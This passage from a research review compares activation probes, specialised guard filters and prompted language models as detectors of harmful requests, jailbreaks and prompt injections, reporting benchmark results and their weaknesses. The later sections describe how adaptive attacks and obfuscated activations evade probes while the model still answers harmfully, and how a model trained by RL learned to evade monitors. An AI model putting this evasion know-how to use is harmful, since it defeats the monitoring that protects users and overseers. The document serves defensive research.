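The sum is over the words or phrases w in the prompt, and a positive score means "harmful". This method was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% in most combinations. Word counts are nearly enough to pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that a probe detects harm itself. The probe may still rely on something other than words, because two classifiers can give the same labels for different reasons.

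### The same phrasing without the harm

To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with innocent ones and leave the grammar and length alone. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then ran probes trained on the original harmful prompts on these cleaned versions. Finally, they had GPT-4o paraphrase the cleaned prompts, which kept the harmless meaning but changed the phrasing. With AdvBench as the harmful collection and Alpaca as the harmless one, accuracy was as follows:

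| Model | Original data | Cleaned, same phrasing | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The middle column measures false alarms rather than missed attacks. The cleaned prompts are harmless, so 24.4% accuracy means the probe wrongly flagged 75.6% of them. The paper's own commentary on this column is inconsistent.

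When prompts were paraphrased without changing their meaning, the Gemma probe's classification changed for at least 58% of them. This bears directly on the main claim for latent-space methods, that rewording a request doesn't remove the signal a probe detects. If rewording can stop a probe from flagging a harmless request, it might do the same for a harmful one.

Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase harmful requests, however, so they did not measure evasion. Word-for-word substitution also produces odd sentences, such as the one about the bread, and some of the improvement may come from paraphrasing them into more natural ones. The high accuracy in the last column could also come from a probe that treats everything unlike its harmful training prompts as harmless. Such a probe would classify the paraphrased prompts correctly but miss nearly all of HarmBench.

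Vocabulary mattered too. On the safe half of XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words, the probes flagged between 40% and 80%.

The strongest evidence for text filters in this work comes from asking three of the same models, in words, whether a prompt was harmful. They were right on 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each of Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. As a prompted classifier, Llama 3.1 8B caught 99.5% of the HarmBench requests, whereas the two probes on its activations caught 29.0% and 7.5%. The model could evidently recognise the harm, so the probes were at fault. Asking the model requires an additional run, but it needs no training set from which a classifier could learn surface cues instead of harm. Wang and colleagues did not report how the prompted models handled XSTest or the cleaned prompts, so it is unclear whether these models would have raised fewer false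 alarms than the probes on the hardest harmless prompts.

### How much broader training helps

An obvious objection is that these probes were trained on too narrow a range of data. Each was trained on one harmful and one harmless collection, so it could use any difference between the two as a shortcut. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) supports this objection. Its probes also read only the last token, but they were trained on the training data of SafeSwitch, an earlier system that uses a probe to decide when a model should refuse. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they caught at least 99.2% of AdvBench and 96.2% of HarmBench. The collapse that Wang and colleagues found is therefore not inevitable for last-token probes. However, Doda's probes still reacted to alarming words, flagging 23% to 36% of the harmless XSTest prompts.

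Fomin (2026) examined the effect of broader training more systematically in *When Benchmarks Lie*. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, assembled 18 collections with 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to overcome a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material such as emails). Fomin trained linear probes on 17 of the collections, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection.

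For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 on test prompts from collections used in training and 0.912 on prompts from other collections. Three other models also scored above 0.99 on familiar collections and between 0.829 and 0.920 on new ones. These drops are much smaller than in the earlier tests, but recall varied widely between collections. With a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and only 42.8% of HarmBench. When Fomin left both collections out of training at once, recall on the two together fell from about 70% to 45%, so the probe had partly relied on the resemblance between them.

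A large training set can still contain few examples of the kind of prompt being tested. Of the roughly 49,000 malicious prompts, only 920 came from AdvBench and HarmBench. With HarmBench left out, the probe had only AdvBench's 520 prompts to learn plain harmful requests from, and most of its other malicious examples were injections or attempts to extract a password. This may be why it did so much worse on HarmBench than Doda's probes did.

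Fomin also found that a classifier could tell from a prompt's activations which collection it came from, with 89.1% accuracy. Most collections were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was a shortcut that often gave the right label. Information about the source seems to overlap with the signal for harm. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the collections, accuracy on new collections fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

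The studies by Wang and colleagues and by Fomin show that probes can generalise badly, but not that they generalise worse than text classifiers with the same training. Wang and colleagues tested their word counts only on familiar data, and Fomin compared the probes with ready-made text filters that had learned from other data. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers would have to train a text classifier on the same collections as the probe, leaving out the same one each time.

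### Jailbreaks that the last token does not reveal

Jailbreaks are a harder test for probes than a new collection of plain requests. Doda took harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and put them into existing jailbreak templates. The requests themselves did not change, so any drop in recall must come from the text around them. The probes caught about 95% of the plain requests on all three models, but recall on the jailbreak versions fell to 86.9% for Mistral 7B, 72.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.6% for OLMo 3 7B.

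Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but add to the already frequent false positives on XSTest. A larger probe did not solve the problem either. The original probes first compressed each activation vector to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised Llama's recall on jailbreaks from 72.2% to 78.0%, left Mistral's almost unchanged and reduced OLMo's to 55.7%.

Doda then ran the same probes on every token of the prompts they had missed. In all 279 cases where Doda could locate the original request inside the jailbreak, the probe gave a high score there and a low one at the end. Flagging a prompt if any token scored high caught every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. A high score in the middle of a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the probe had recognised the request.

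A method that uses the whole sequence of activations worked much better. Doda reduced each token's vector to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which are statistical models of how a sequence moves between unobserved states. One learned from harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones, none of them jailbreaks. For a new prompt with T tokens and reduced vectors z_1 to z_T, the score is

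s = (1/T) × [log p_harmful(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z_1, …, z_T)]

The score is high when the model of harmful prompts assigns the sequence a higher probability than the other model does. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores just because of their length. This method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. It also caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that Llama's last-token probe had missed.

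These results support the reply that Wang and colleagues tested a weak kind of probe. An important doubt remains because Doda did not put harmless requests into the same jailbreak templates. The sequence method might be responding to the templates, which are also much longer than a typical XSTest question. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished detector.

Jailbreaks also differ from one another inside the model. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that applied 35 methods to 300 harmful prompts. They trained probes on the last token's activations in five open models to predict whether an attempt would succeed. On methods included in the training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for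 guessing.

The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left each one out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Non-linear probes had the same difficulty. The exception was a Mistral model, on which all types of probe transferred better.

This is strong evidence against a single internal sign of a successful jailbreak, and it fits the finding in *HARC* that three attacks each affected the signals for harm and refusal differently. It is weaker evidence against probes for harm, because every request in the data was harmful and the probes had to predict which ones the model would answer. A probe could fail at that and still correctly classify every request as harmful.

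### Published jailbreaks against text filters

The sceptics' evidence in favour of text filters comes from tests against the same sort of attack. Xin and colleagues ran ten published jailbreak methods against seven models and checked the prompts and answers with six filters. They concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they tried.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because one of the six filters was the first version of Prompt Guard, which also flagged every harmless prompt. With that filter in the set, any attack would be "caught by at least one filter." The results for o3 are more informative. In every combination of attack and model, at most 9% of the prompts got past o3 at both the input and the output stage. The highest figure was 48% for Llama Guard and 81% for OpenAI's moderation service.

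The gap between weak and strong readers was widest for an attack that obscures the text of the request. Depending on the model under attack, the moderation service caught between 1% and 10% of these prompts at the input stage, and Llama Guard caught between 35% and 56%. o3 caught at least 97%. GradSafe, the only filter in the comparison that uses a model's internals, caught none. Its failure is weak evidence about probes because it relies on gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make a given answer more likely. But it does show that a filter with access to a model's internals can still miss disguised text.

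However, o3 is slow and had a 14% false positive rate on undisguised prompts. Xin and colleagues didn't test harmless requests in jailbreak form, so o3 may also have recognised some attacks by their strange appearance.

The attacks were mostly static, which matters because an attack that adapts to the filter can succeed far more often. In a small additional experiment, the researchers changed one attack so that it kept trying until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation service. Its success rate rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% with no filter. The average number of rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4. The researchers did not repeat this with o3 or Llama Guard.

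### General models against specialised filters

BELLS, a benchmark from the French research centre CeSIA, compares how filters handle both harmful content and disguise. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) describes its 990 plain prompts, divided into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions of them. The paper compares five specialised filters with six general models, which were given little more than an instruction to classify the prompt as harmful or benign. Its title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones.

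They ranked the systems by a score that combines the detection rates D for direct and jailbreak prompts with the false positive rate FPR:

BELLS score = ¼ D_direct + ¼ D_jailbreak + ½ (1 − FPR)

For GPT-4 this gives ¼ × 0.866 + ¼ × 0.868 + ½ × 0.985 = 0.926, the highest score. The table shows some of the others. The headings of the two detection columns in the paper's main results appear to be swapped, judging by the paper's breakdown of direct prompts by type of harm. The table corrects this, which doesn't change the scores because both rates have equal weight.

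| System | Kind | Direct | Jailbreak | False positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | general model | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | general model | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| NeMo | GPT-3.5 with a detailed prompt | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
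| Prompt Guard | specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

Filters that do very little score too well on this measure, since one that never flagged anything would get 0.5. The measure is also somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which are meant to detect jailbreaks and injections, not harmful requests in plain language. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that a filter in real use has to handle both.

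The score leaves out harmless prompts written in jailbreak form, which reveal a more serious weakness. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, a forum post by the same team, reports that some specialised filters flag any question in a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. These filters had learned to detect the template regardless of the request, the same failing Wang and colleagues found in probes. It seems to come from training a small classifier on labelled examples, whether text or activations.

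A general model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour conflicted with its own classification on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half, often because the model answered a request it had classified as harmful. This is a reason to use a prompted classifier even when the same model serves as both the classifier and the model being protected.

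Specialised filters have since improved. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and revised the original conclusion. On plain harmful requests, the guard model Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% and flagged none of 300 harmless prompts. The best general model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% with 0.3% false positives. The difference is not significant, but gpt-oss-120b took almost four times as long. Claude Sonnet 4.6, also a capable model, caught only 74.0%, although in a separate test a longer prompt raised its overall accuracy by ten points.

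General models again did better than specialised filters on jailbreaks. This time the test included harmless requests in jailbreak form, and the median false positive rate was 14.2% for general models and 50.4% for specialised filters. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, at 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of jailbreaks and flagged 15.9% of harmless prompts. Newer models in the same family mostly raised fewer false alarms but did not catch more attacks. GPT-5.4, for instance, flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts but caught only 86.4% of jailbreaks.

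Nearly all of them failed against one disguise, ASCII art, in which the researchers drew the letters of a prompt out of keyboard characters. The median general model caught 10.1% of harmful prompts in this form and the median specialised filter 43.1%. The two systems that caught most of them also flagged most of the harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues did not check whether a model would answer such prompts. If the protected model cannot read them, the misses do no damage, just as a probe can safely miss a cipher that the model has not learned. But the general models in this test had to reply with a single digit, and a model that missed a prompt under that limit might be able to read it when allowed to reason at length before answering.

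## Probes and text classifiers tested on the same inputs

To find out which kind of detector misses fewer attacks, researchers have to test both on the same prompts at the same false-positive rate. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind came close to this when they compared probes with prompted Gemini models on requests for help with cyberattacks. Fomin compared a linear probe with off-the-shelf text filters on a wider range of attacks.

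### The Gemini experiment

The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also one of the three prompted classifiers. Comparing these two detectors is especially informative because the same network processes the prompt both times. If prompted Flash catches a request that the probe misses, the model probably interpreted the request correctly.

Cyberattacks are a difficult subject for any detector because harmful requests resemble useful ones. A request to find weaknesses in code may come from an attacker or from the programmer fixing it.

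The training set contained about 3,200 prompts. Nearly all were short, and only 41 were multi-turn attacks, in which a conversation starts innocently and becomes malicious over several messages. The test sets covered much more. Five contained harmful inputs:

- short, plain requests
- requests under publicly known jailbreaks
- requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as narratives
- multi-turn attacks
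- long prompts, with a harmful request before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code

Four more datasets contained harmless inputs. One held short ordinary prompts, and another held long ones that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The other two held security questions that resemble attacks, one as single prompts and the other as conversations. Kramár and colleagues left long prompts out of the main training set because including them made training take 22 times as much compute.

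They ranked the detectors by a weighted error, and the totals they published fit this formula:

weighted error = (5M + 2S + 50R) / 57

M is the average miss rate over the five harmful sets, S is the average false positive rate on the two sets of security questions, and R is the average false positive rate on the two sets of ordinary prompts. Flash had M = 11.5%, S = 16.9% and R = 0.5%, which gives (57.5 + 33.8 + 25) / 57 = 2.04%. The large weight on R keeps a detector from scoring well by flagging everything.

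### How a probe combines its scores

A probe can score every token in a prompt, but it has to turn those scores into one verdict. The simplest design takes the mean. If s_j is the score of token j and the prompt has n tokens, the result is

mean = (s_1 + … + s_n) / n

An attention probe takes a weighted average instead. It learns to give each token a relevance a_j as well as a score:

attention = Σ exp(a_j) s_j / Σ exp(a_j)

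Tokens with high relevance count for more, but every token still counts for something. A rolling-window probe computes the same weighted average separately for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest result:

rolling = max over t of [ Σ exp(a_j) s_j / Σ exp(a_j) ], with j from t − 9 to t

MultiMax, another design from the same study, keeps only the highest-scoring token. In the study, the attention, rolling-window and MultiMax probes first pass the activations through a small neural network. They then run several scoring calculations in parallel, each with its own learned weights, and combine the results.

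Suppose ten consecutive tokens express a harmful request and score 4 each, while every other token scores −1. The probe flags a prompt whose result is above 0. For the attention probe, let the harmful tokens have a relevance of 5 and the others 0, so that each harmful token weighs about 148 times as much as a harmless one. The results depend on how much harmless text surrounds the request:

| Prompt length | Mean | Attention | Rolling window |
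|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.50 | 3.97 | 4 |
| 1,000 tokens | −0.95 | 2.00 | 4 |
| 10,000 tokens | −0.995 | −0.35 | 4 |

A prompt with no harmful tokens would score −1, so at 10,000 tokens the mean is almost the same as it would be without the request. Attention delays this problem but doesn't remove it, because thousands of tokens with small weights eventually outweigh ten with large weights.

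Taking a maximum also makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because they offer more chances for an accidental high score. If each window of harmless text had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, and these chances were independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm about 59% of the time.

*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) tested the same weakness on another task, detecting personal data inserted into documents of up to 2,048 tokens. A probe that averaged the activations was 72% accurate, while a MultiMax probe got all 100 test documents right. The two probes also read different layers, so the averaging may not account for the whole difference.

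### Where each detector missed attacks

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. They then chose the rolling-window probe for further experiments. The table shows the share of harmful inputs that each detector missed. The "highest token" variant is a rolling-window probe that uses the MultiMax rule after training, and the "moving average" probe smooths the token scores before taking the highest.

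| Detector | Plain | Known jailbreaks | Narratives | Multi-turn | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 70.48% | 47.56% | 63.32% | 99.13% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37% | 2.95% | 14.15% | 5.41% | 1.73% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 2.40% | 43.39% | 35.91% | 87.88% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 8.58% | 2.41% | 42.46% | 26.25% | 3.03% |
| Rolling-window probe, highest token | 8.12% | 3.58% | 22.97% | 22.01% | 1.73% |
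| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37% | 10.64% | 41.76% | 27.41% | 55.41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58% | 8.74% | 20.65% | 13.51% | 6.06% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01% | 10.64% | 33.87% | 20.85% | 13.42% |

The same detectors raised these false alarms:

| Detector | Ordinary, short | Ordinary, long | Security questions | Security conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
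| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.41% | 8.20% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 16.78% | 75.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.07% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 6.71% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Rolling-window probe, highest token | 0.5% | 1.85% | 12.75% | 11.48% | 2.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.7% | 0.2% | 25.50% | 14.75% | 3.71% |
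| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.09% | 19.67% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.71% | 13.11% | 2.21% |

In the paper's table, the prompted models Flash and Pro both had a lower weighted error than the "highest token" probe, although the paper's commentary ranks the probe above every prompted model.

On long prompts, the results closely match the worked example. The mean probe missed nearly every attack and the attention probe missed 88%, while the rolling-window probe missed 3%. None of the three had trained on long prompts. The moving-average probe missed even fewer attacks, but it flagged 13.55% of ordinary long prompts and three-quarters of the harmless security conversations.

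Text classifiers also miss harmful passages more often in long inputs. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 13 guard models on short harmful texts placed inside neutral Wikipedia articles. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 dropped from 66% to 14.5%, and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard from 84% to 69%. When Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful text to fill the whole input, average recall fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length. One of their remedies is to split the input into chunks and check each one, much like a rolling window.

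The selected probe missed 2.41% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.74% for Flash and 70.48% for the mean probe. A likely reason is that many of these jailbreaks add material around a request but leave the request readable. A probe that relies on the most suspicious passage can still detect the request, whereas the mean probe averages over the whole input, which dilutes the signal.

The order reverses for requests rewritten as narratives. The selected probe missed 183 of the 431 requests, and Flash missed 89. The rewriting may have left no short passage that resembled the direct requests in the probe's training data, whereas a prompted model can consider what the user is requesting through the story as a whole.

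An automated search had improved the general instructions for writing the narratives, which raised the rate of successful attacks from 20% to 26%. But each prompt was rewritten only once, and the rewrites were not tailored to the selected probe. The 42% miss rate therefore reflects how the probe handles an unfamiliar style, and a determined attacker could evade it more often.

The miss rate also depends on how the probe combines its scores. The "highest token" variant missed 22.97% of the narratives, almost as few as Flash, but flagged about twice as many harmless security questions as the selected probe.

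Flash missed 13.51% of multi-turn attacks and the selected probe missed 26.25%. The training set contained only 41 such conversations, which gave the probe few examples to learn from. Flash had more false alarms on harmless security conversations, but judging from the percentages, this test set probably contained only 61 of them, so the difference is about five conversations.

### What the missing threshold hides

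Each probe produces a score, so Kramár and colleagues could choose the threshold that minimised the weighted error on their validation data. The prompted models gave only a verdict, with no threshold to adjust. Rewording the instructions can make such a model stricter or more lenient, but the alternative prompts only exchanged misses for false alarms.

The first table therefore compares detectors at different false positive rates. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, and Flash flagged 0.25% (rounded above). An appendix reports results with a different weighting, where a miss counts a fifth as much and the chosen thresholds are stricter. With that weighting, the selected design flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts, slightly fewer than Flash. It missed 7.67% of the known jailbreaks, still fewer than Flash, but its miss rate on narratives rose to 69.61%.

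In this fairer comparison, the probe's advantage on known jailbreaks almost disappears and its disadvantage on narratives grows. The match is still imperfect, because the probe at this setting flagged only 2% of the harmless security questions, while Flash flagged 14%. A provider that cares most about not obstructing security professionals might accept more misses in exchange for fewer false flags.

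### Passing the doubtful prompts to Flash

Kramár and colleagues also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. A prompted model decides the cases in between.

The cascade had a lower weighted error than either detector alone when it sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. A cascade could also outperform Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, because running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a prompted model. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

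Sending more prompts to Flash lowered the weighted error at first, but then raised it again, so the probe must have been right on some prompts that Flash got wrong. This matches the two tables, where the probe did better on known jailbreaks and Flash did better on narratives.

### A linear probe against several text filters

Fomin's comparison covers many more kinds of attack but uses a much simpler probe, a linear classifier on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B that reads only the final token of the user's message. Fomin again tested the probe only on datasets excluded from its training (leave-one-dataset-out testing). This restriction did not apply to the ready-made text filters, some of which may have been trained on these public datasets.

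The text filters were Prompt Guard 2, Llama Guard 3 and a prompted classifier that used Llama 3.1 8B itself. At its standard threshold of 0.5, the probe caught 69.7% of plainly harmful requests, while Llama Guard caught 97.4%. The probe caught more jailbreaks than Llama Guard (71.2% against 28.9%) and more indirect injections (66.7% against 27.4%), which hide instructions in emails, tables or code. But the probe also flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for Llama Guard.

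An appendix removes this difference by setting the probe's threshold so that its false positive rate matches each text filter's in turn. The table shows the share of attacks caught. "Extraction" means attempts to make a model reveal a secret password.

| | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injection | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At 0.4% false positives** | | | | |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
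| Probe | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| **At 3.0% false positives** | | | | |
| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| **At 4.4% false positives** | | | | |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

Llama Guard, which filters harmful content, and Prompt Guard, which filters attempts to override instructions, each did best on the attacks they were meant for. The probe was trained on both kinds of attack and performed more evenly across them, but it needed a setting that allowed many false positives. At the strictest setting, Prompt Guard caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe and nearly twice as many indirect injections. Fomin writes in the summary that the probe leads on indirect attacks at equal false positive rates. It does beat Llama Guard and the prompted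 model, but not Prompt Guard.

The strict setting matters most for a service that acts directly on the detector's output, because harmful prompts are rare. At looser settings, a second check has to catch the false alarms. Emails caused many of them. At the standard threshold, the probe flagged 17.4% of messages from the Enron collection, an archive of ordinary office email, but only 0.4% of the instructions in Dolly.

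The prompted model's 7.1% detection rate on indirect injection is weak evidence about prompted classifiers in general. Fomin tried four prompts on a smaller sample, and detection ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt that caught 93% also flagged 18.9% of harmless inputs, including nine in ten of the harmless emails from one collection. A prompt with three worked examples caught 46.0% at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at 3.4%. The probe still caught more indirect injections, but a better prompt removed a large part of the gap. Llama 3.1 8B is also much worse than Flash at understanding text.

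Results also depend heavily on which text classifier is used. Two others, from ProtectAI and Deepset, were both built on the small language model DeBERTa and trained to detect prompt injection. ProtectAI's caught 73.6% of jailbreaks but only 8% of indirect injections and no plainly harmful requests, and it flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. Deepset's caught nearly everything but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

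Unlike text filters, probes give results that depend on the model they read. On a collection of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of attacks, while one trained the same way on Qwen 3.5 2B caught none. Even on the larger Llama 3.3 70B, recall was 28.7% at one layer and 64.8% at another. A provider that changes its model can't assume that a retrained probe will perform as the old one did.

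### Probe design and the value of activations

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of using activations, because the probes and text filters also differed in training data, size or both. Tsatsos isolated it by training the same simple classifier on the same 450 XSTest prompts, once with activations and once with text counts. On types of prompt held out from training, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the text classifiers' in all four model families.

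XSTest suits this experiment unusually well because its harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the probes' advantage over word counts ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Activations add information that word counts lack, but how much depends on the test.

Which tokens a probe reads can matter as much. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each prompt, mostly near the end. The errors rarely changed how the model interpreted the request, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4% for a linear probe that reads only the last token. A small neural network reading the same token did no better, but attention and MultiMax probes that read the whole prompt lost at most half a percentage point.

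When the errors affected every second word, those two probes lost about 4 points and a neural network that averaged over all tokens lost 17. David and colleagues did not test a text classifier on the misspelled prompts, so it is unclear whether one would have done better. The result is still evidence against the idea that activations depend only on meaning.

*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) combines a probe with a prompt. The system adds a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activations at the end of this instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the answer. On collections left out of training, the instruction raised the average recall of a single-token probe on Llama 3.1 8B from 31% to 51% at a 1% false positive rate. The gain was larger for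 a Gemma model and under 5 points for a Qwen model. Even with the instruction, the Llama probe caught only 44.8% of HarmBench.

David and Fomin also compared ways for a probe to combine scores from all tokens. On these mostly chat-length prompts, switching between a mean, attention and MultiMax changed the AUC by at most 3.1 points. The choice therefore matters mainly when harmless text surrounds a harmful passage, as in long prompts and many known jailbreaks.

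For those disguises, a classifier's design matters more than whether it uses text or activations. In the Gemini study, replacing the mean probe with the rolling-window probe cut the weighted error by 3.5 percentage points, while the rolling-window probe and Flash differed by 0.6 points. A provider can expect a well-designed probe to give results close to those of a capable prompted model on such inputs, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

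The selected design, however, missed nearly as many narratives as the mean probe did. The variant that came close to Flash on narratives flagged more harmless security questions than the selected design did. When an attacker rewrites the request itself, a strong prompted model has so far been the better detector, even though the probe reads activations from that same model.

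## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

Most of the attacks described so far were static. The narratives that often got past the Gemini probe, for example, were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knows about a probe can search for a request that the model will answer harmfully and the probe won't flag. The second dispute is whether latent-space methods keep any advantage over text filters against such an attacker.

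### No special protection inside the model

A model computes its activations from the vectors that represent the prompt through a series of smooth operations, and a probe adds one more, so the probe's score is a smooth function of those vectors. A small change to the vectors causes a small change in the score, which anyone with both the model and the probe can calculate in advance. The same is true of a neural text classifier, and placing the detector inside the model does not prevent the calculation.

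The length of the activation vectors also favours the attacker. For a linear probe,

change in total = w · (change in h)

Suppose h has 4,096 entries and every weight in w is either 0.01 or −0.01. Moving each entry by 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score reduces the total by 4,096 × 0.01 × 0.05, or about 2.05. A prompt that started with a total of 2 and a score of 0.88 now scores just under 0.5 and passes, although no entry has moved far.

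Users can change the activations only by changing the text, and the new activations must still lead the model to a harmful answer. This second constraint is the best reason to expect some protection from latent-space methods. A prompt can fool a separate text classifier without affecting the main model, but an attack on a probe has to alter activations that the model uses. But a linear probe reads only one direction, and the model may carry the information it needs in others, so experiments are needed to measure how much the constraint hinders attackers.

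### What evasion costs the attacker

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) cut the recall of probes trained to detect harm from 100% to 0% while still jailbreaking the model 90% of the time. Their attacks produce obfuscated activations, which a monitor classifies as harmless although the model goes on to behave harmfully. The result rules out the strong claim that a probe will always detect when a model acts on a harmful request. The paper qualifies this result in two ways.

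Some probe designs resisted evasion better than others. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) suggests which ones, although it trained the model itself to evade. A model that had learned to evade one type of probe usually evaded other types too, except those that take the highest token score or use attention. Taking the highest score may help because the attacker has to hide every suspicious token. Bailey and colleagues still conclude that such design choices reduce the vulnerability to evasion without removing it.

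Evasion also made the model worse at a complex task, a loss the researchers call the obfuscation tax. An earlier version of the paper, *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024), describes the experiment, in which a small Gemma model wrote SQL database queries and monitors tried to detect that it was doing so. The researchers chose SQL because they could run each query and check the result. The attack cut the monitors' recall to almost zero, and nearly all the outputs still contained SQL. But with all four types of monitor, fewer queries were correct when the attack had to evade monitoring at more of the model's 26 layers.

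How much performance the model loses when an attacker evades the monitor probably depends on how hard the task is. An attacker who wants one short fact may lose nothing, while one who wants a long piece of working code may get something useless. Evading text filters can cause a similar loss, since the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues studied greatly reduced Claude's accuracy on hard science questions. The SQL attacks changed the model's input vectors directly, which users of a chat service cannot do, so an attacker limited to text might lose more performance or fail altogether.

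### A probe and a text classifier under attack

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, compared a linear probe on a model's activations with a text classifier, before and after an adaptive attack. They gave Qwen3-4B the role of a customer service agent and tried to make it abandon that role through prompt injection. The probe read layer 24 of 36, where replacing the activations was most effective at making the model resist. The text classifier was ProtectAI's ready-made injection detector.

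The layer-24 probe caught every attack under five kinds of static disguise, including misspelling, synonyms and Base64. A probe at layer 1 caught only 13.3% of the attacks that replaced letters with similar-looking digits. Wen and colleagues then used full access to the layer-24 probe to optimise an attack against it. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe's recall fell from 1.000 to 0.475, and the model still followed the injected instructions. The text classifier's recall on the same inputs fell from 0.625 to 0.600.

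The attack was adapted to the probe but not to the text classifier, so these figures do not show that text classifiers are sturdier. All four recall figures are multiples of one fortieth, so there may have been as few as 40 test prompts, in which case the text classifier missed one more than before. The experiment does show that an attack on a probe need not fool a text classifier, and that perfect recall on static disguises is weak evidence of recall on adaptive ones. Text filters are also vulnerable to adaptive attacks, as Xin and colleagues found with OpenAI's moderation service.

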